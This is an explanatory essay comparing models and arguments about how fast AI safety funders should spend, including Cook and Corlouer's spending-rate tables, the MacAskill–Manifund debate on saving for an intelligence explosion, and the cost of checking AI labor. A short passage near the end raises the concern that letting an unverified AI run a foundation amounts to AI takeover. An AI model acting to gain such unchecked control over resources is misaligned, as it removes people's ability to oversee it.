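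### Spending 5% to 35% a year

The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels differ in how likely success would have been if AGI had arrived in 2022 and in how steep the curve is. Two entries are ranges because Cook and Corlouer's text gives more than one figure for them.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
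|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success in 2022) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

About half the spending goes to research and half to influence. The effective altruism movement was spending at most about 3% a year on AI risk at the time, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that it should spend faster.

The best spending rate depends most on the timeline in the hard cases, probably because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as spending grows. If AGI is close, only rapid spending can get a funder past the flat part of the curve. If AGI is decades away, a funder can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. For the same reason, a funder with $400 million instead of the assumed $4 billion should save more at first, and one with $40 billion should spend at a much higher rate.

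The 2030 column best matches a funder's situation today, because its median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and the Metaculus median of 2033 was seven years away in early 2026.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for only five minutes. In a follow-up, he drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. When he allowed one change of rate, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few random draws, but they weaken the case for rates such as 35%, which are best only if the funder is right about both a short timeline and a hard problem.

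The gain from perfect scheduling is also modest. In most cases, the best schedule is 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's investment return. It is 12% to 39% better than spending 4% every year if the median date is 2030, and 2% to 12% better if it is 2050.

### Money for a last-minute rush

Cook and Corlouer also add a fire alarm to their model, from which the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is. If the alarm comes six months before AGI and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, the value of its plan rises by 36%. If it comes a year before AGI and the funder can spend 20%, the value rises by 56%.

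These figures assume that the alarm always comes and is never wrong, so they are closer to the value of a perfect warning than of one a funder is likely to get. They don't justify a large reserve either. Cook guesses that extra money adds little research in an emergency, with an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3, so a tenth of the money would still produce 89% as much last-minute research. The alarm even raises the best rate of spending before it comes, perhaps because last-minute work builds on what the funder already has.

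Money held in reserve would be worth much more if cheap AI labor let a funder turn it into research within weeks, without hiring anyone.

### A constant price for research

In their main results, Cook and Corlouer treat safety research and AI capabilities as independent, so AI progress never lowers the price of research. They acknowledge that AI assistants could speed up research, but don't expect the omission to have much effect. To include it, they suggest either letting the price of research fall over time or representing a period of highly capable AI as a fire alarm with high returns to spending.

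The changing price of research probably matters more now. In the model, a dollar invested for a year at 8.5% buys 8.5% more research. If AI labor made up 30% of the cost of research and its price fell tenfold in that year, the same invested dollar would buy about 49% more. If AI labor made up the whole cost, it would buy almost 11 times as much. The recommended spending rates are therefore probably too high for research that AI will soon be able to do.

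They aren't necessarily too high for the whole budget. Cheaper AI doesn't obviously make influence cheaper, since much influence depends on trust between people, and the model already includes a rising price for influence. If cheaper AI lowers only the price of research, a funder should buy more of its influence early and more of its automatable research later.

Cook and Corlouer think their model's greatest weakness, especially for long timelines, is that it leaves out research by other groups. Cheaper AI makes this omission more serious, because those groups will probably do more of the research.

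In an alternate model, Cook and Corlouer separate building capacity from using it. Capacity includes skills, people and trust, which grow. The funder can use up capacity to produce direct work that soon loses its value, such as safety features for current AI systems. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, it should use up at most about 3% of its capacity a year at first, compared with 5% to 10% with a median of 2030. The funder can therefore spend money early and still save most of the effort for later, if the money goes to training people and building organizations.

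### What leftover money is worth

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model with much lower spending rates. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If it has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can spend its remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

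If the median AGI date is about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If it is a decade away, the best rate is 5% a year for that decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Two assumptions help explain why these rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's. Dickens's model gives value to money left over after AGI, while theirs gives it none. In an earlier draft that also gave it none, Dickens found much higher spending, sometimes of the entire budget. He also assumes that the funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so spending quickly carries no penalty. This assumption is unrealistic for hiring people but may become more realistic for AI labor.

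### The argument for waiting

Funders are now debating when to spend their money. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI makes AI research progress far faster than before. He discusses the idea with his colleague Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which they describe as research in progress.

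MacAskill expects donors who take advanced AI seriously to earn very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money, because markets haven't fully priced in what AI will do. He also expects AI to replace the skilled staff that charities struggle to hire. If AI could fully substitute for these people, hiring would no longer limit charities' growth. A donor could then have large numbers of AIs research biological defense, information security, how AI systems work, or neglected parts of philosophy.

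MacAskill doesn't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find great bargains for a while, when AI has made thinking cheap but other prices haven't yet adjusted. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October conversation, he and his colleague Mia Taylor again discuss spending on AI labor during the intelligence explosion, and uses for money after superintelligence.

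Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from August 2026, argues for spending much sooner. It reports that an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggests a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Spread evenly, the draft's figure is about 1.5% of today's budget a year, and Manifund's is about 9% to 15%. Manifund passes donors' money to charitable projects, so it has an interest in donors giving early.

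The two-date example can favor spending either 5% now or 30% to 50%, depending on the assumptions. With square-root returns and a 50% chance that saved money will be useful, 5% is best if a saved dollar buys 21 times as much as a dollar spent now, and 30% to 50% is best if it buys about three to four times as much. With logarithmic returns, 5% is too little unless the donor is about 95% sure that saved money will be useful, even if a saved dollar buys 100 times as much.

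### How much will savings grow?

An investment would have to nearly double every year to grow tenfold by the end of 2029. One reader of Manifund's essay doubted that such returns are available, arguing that anyone who could reliably earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

Large losses are also possible. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

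In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. By itself, a 10% chance of an 80% loss lowers expected savings by only 8%, which is small next to a possible tenfold gain. But Chen suspects that most big funders of AI safety depend heavily on AI wealth, so a crash would hit them together. Another person he consulted thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had stalled.

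### Will later donors make saved money less useful?

Manifund's main objection is that other donors' money will grow as well. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. By then, the wealth of future donors who hold AI shares has also grown tenfold, so they could give $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion. The donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of that year's funding.

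How much this matters depends again on how fast returns diminish. Giving $1 billion now does about 70 times as much good as giving $10 billion later if returns are logarithmic, but only about 2.6 times as much if they follow a square root. If AI labor also became ten times cheaper, the later gift would do about 20% more good than the earlier one under square-root returns. Under logarithmic returns, the 70 to 1 ratio wouldn't change, because the lower price helps every donor equally. These comparisons leave out the chance that the threat comes before the later gift, a chance that favors giving now.

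Manifund's trillion-dollar total is probably too high. DT Next's *Charitable Wealth* reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add up to $100 billion a year to American giving across all causes, though she expects much of it to go toward the transition to advanced AI and what comes after. If only a tenth of Manifund's total went to the same work as the donor's gift, giving now would do about seven times as much good as giving later under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns, giving later would do about 18% more good, even without cheaper AI.

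When some of the money will come from later donors, a low spending rate for the whole community can mean a very high one for donors who can already give. In the two-date example with square-root returns, the best plan is to spend 11% of all the money now. If only a tenth of that money is available today, current donors should spend all of theirs.

Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors than for large ones. One likely reason is that a small gift doesn't use up the best opportunities, and more of those opportunities are still open if large donors are saving.

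### Who will be in charge?

MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI run their foundation. Manifund objects that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment amounts to letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend the money while people still have power, using AI for the many tasks it can already do.

The objection is strongest for alignment research, because a donor can't safely leave that work to AI until someone has aligned the AI and found a way to confirm it. The objection is weaker for vaccine design or secure software, where people can check the results without trusting the system that produced them.

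A reader of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quoted the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that money spent late will have little effect because by then either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Another reader attributed Mowshowitz's disagreement with MacAskill to a difference in values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives could still vary enormously in how good they are, so he puts more weight on improving them than Mowshowitz does. A donor who shares MacAskill's view has more use for money after the most dangerous period.

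### Time that money can't buy

Organizations need time to work out what to do, build trust and gain public legitimacy. Donors also learn from seeing which grants succeed. Manifund argues that giving now starts both processes. It also doubts that donors can move quickly from small sums to enormous ones and still give well.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He worries that his argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on a series of real-world lessons that AI labor can't speed up. He also thinks the best use of money today is often to prepare to give more money later, and to give it faster and more effectively. Manifund replies that such preparation is hard to distinguish from ordinary giving, because funding an organization to do useful work also prepares it to use more money.

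The two sides therefore agree on some early spending. By Manifund's account, MacAskill would still fund today's best opportunities, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks there are many more such opportunities, and points to the $20 billion it expects campaigns and their backers to spend on the 2026 US elections. That figure shows that politics can absorb the money, but it doesn't measure how much good an extra dollar would do there. Another reader mentioned growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Both take a long time and would be most useful if finished before AGI.

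One risk of saving for a long time is that the donor's values may drift. Forethought acknowledges this and suggests irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. But it also warns that spending too much too quickly can attract grifters and distort a field.

### How much money can the field use?

Before Anthropic went public, one analyst estimated that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from people with Anthropic shares. Another person, whom the analyst considered reasonable, estimated $40 billion. Safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year.

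The analyst concluded that there was around 30 times more money than these organizations could use. That ratio depends on investment returns so high that about $2 billion today would cover eight years of spending at $1 billion a year. But there would be a surplus even if spending doubled to $2 billion a year and savings earned nothing, because eight years would then cost $16 billion, less than half of the lower estimate.

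Much of this money isn't available yet. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, according to Chen, who expected that its shareholders wouldn't be able to sell freely until about six months later. If so, funding could increase a lot in the spring of 2027. Chen advised spending faster now, because a funder that expects much more money later has little reason to save what it already has.

The analyst also judged that the remaining opportunities were several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the value of the last dollar again. Doubling spending lowers that value by 29% with square-root returns and by 50% with logarithmic returns. The estimate therefore fits the logarithmic case for grants to existing organizations. In that case, the funder in the two-date example should spend more than half of its money now.

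The analyst thought, but was unsure, that buying AI labor during an intelligence explosion might be one of the few ways to use far larger sums. The analyst doubted that the importance of AI labor meant a funder could spend $10 billion or more on it well. The only other large use the analyst suggested was buying control of distant galaxies after the intelligence explosion, if property rights survive. That seemed worse than funding safety work now, even if investments grew a hundredfold as a share of the world's wealth.

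The need to check the AI's work is one reason for doubt. Claude Opus 5.5 has a current list price of $20 per million tokens written, so $10 billion would buy 500 trillion tokens. Reading only one in every thousand would take about 14,000 people a year of full-time work. AI could do most of the checking instead, but then the funder would have to trust that AI.

A funder can test this before it commits a large reserve. It could spend $100,000 on AI labor for one safety problem and $1 million on a similar one, then compare how much useful work from each passes expert review. If the larger budget produced about three times as much, output would be growing roughly with the square root of spending, and saving for AI labor would look attractive. If it produced only a little more, the limit would be people or ideas, and the funder would do more good by spending now to train reviewers and build better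 ways to check results.
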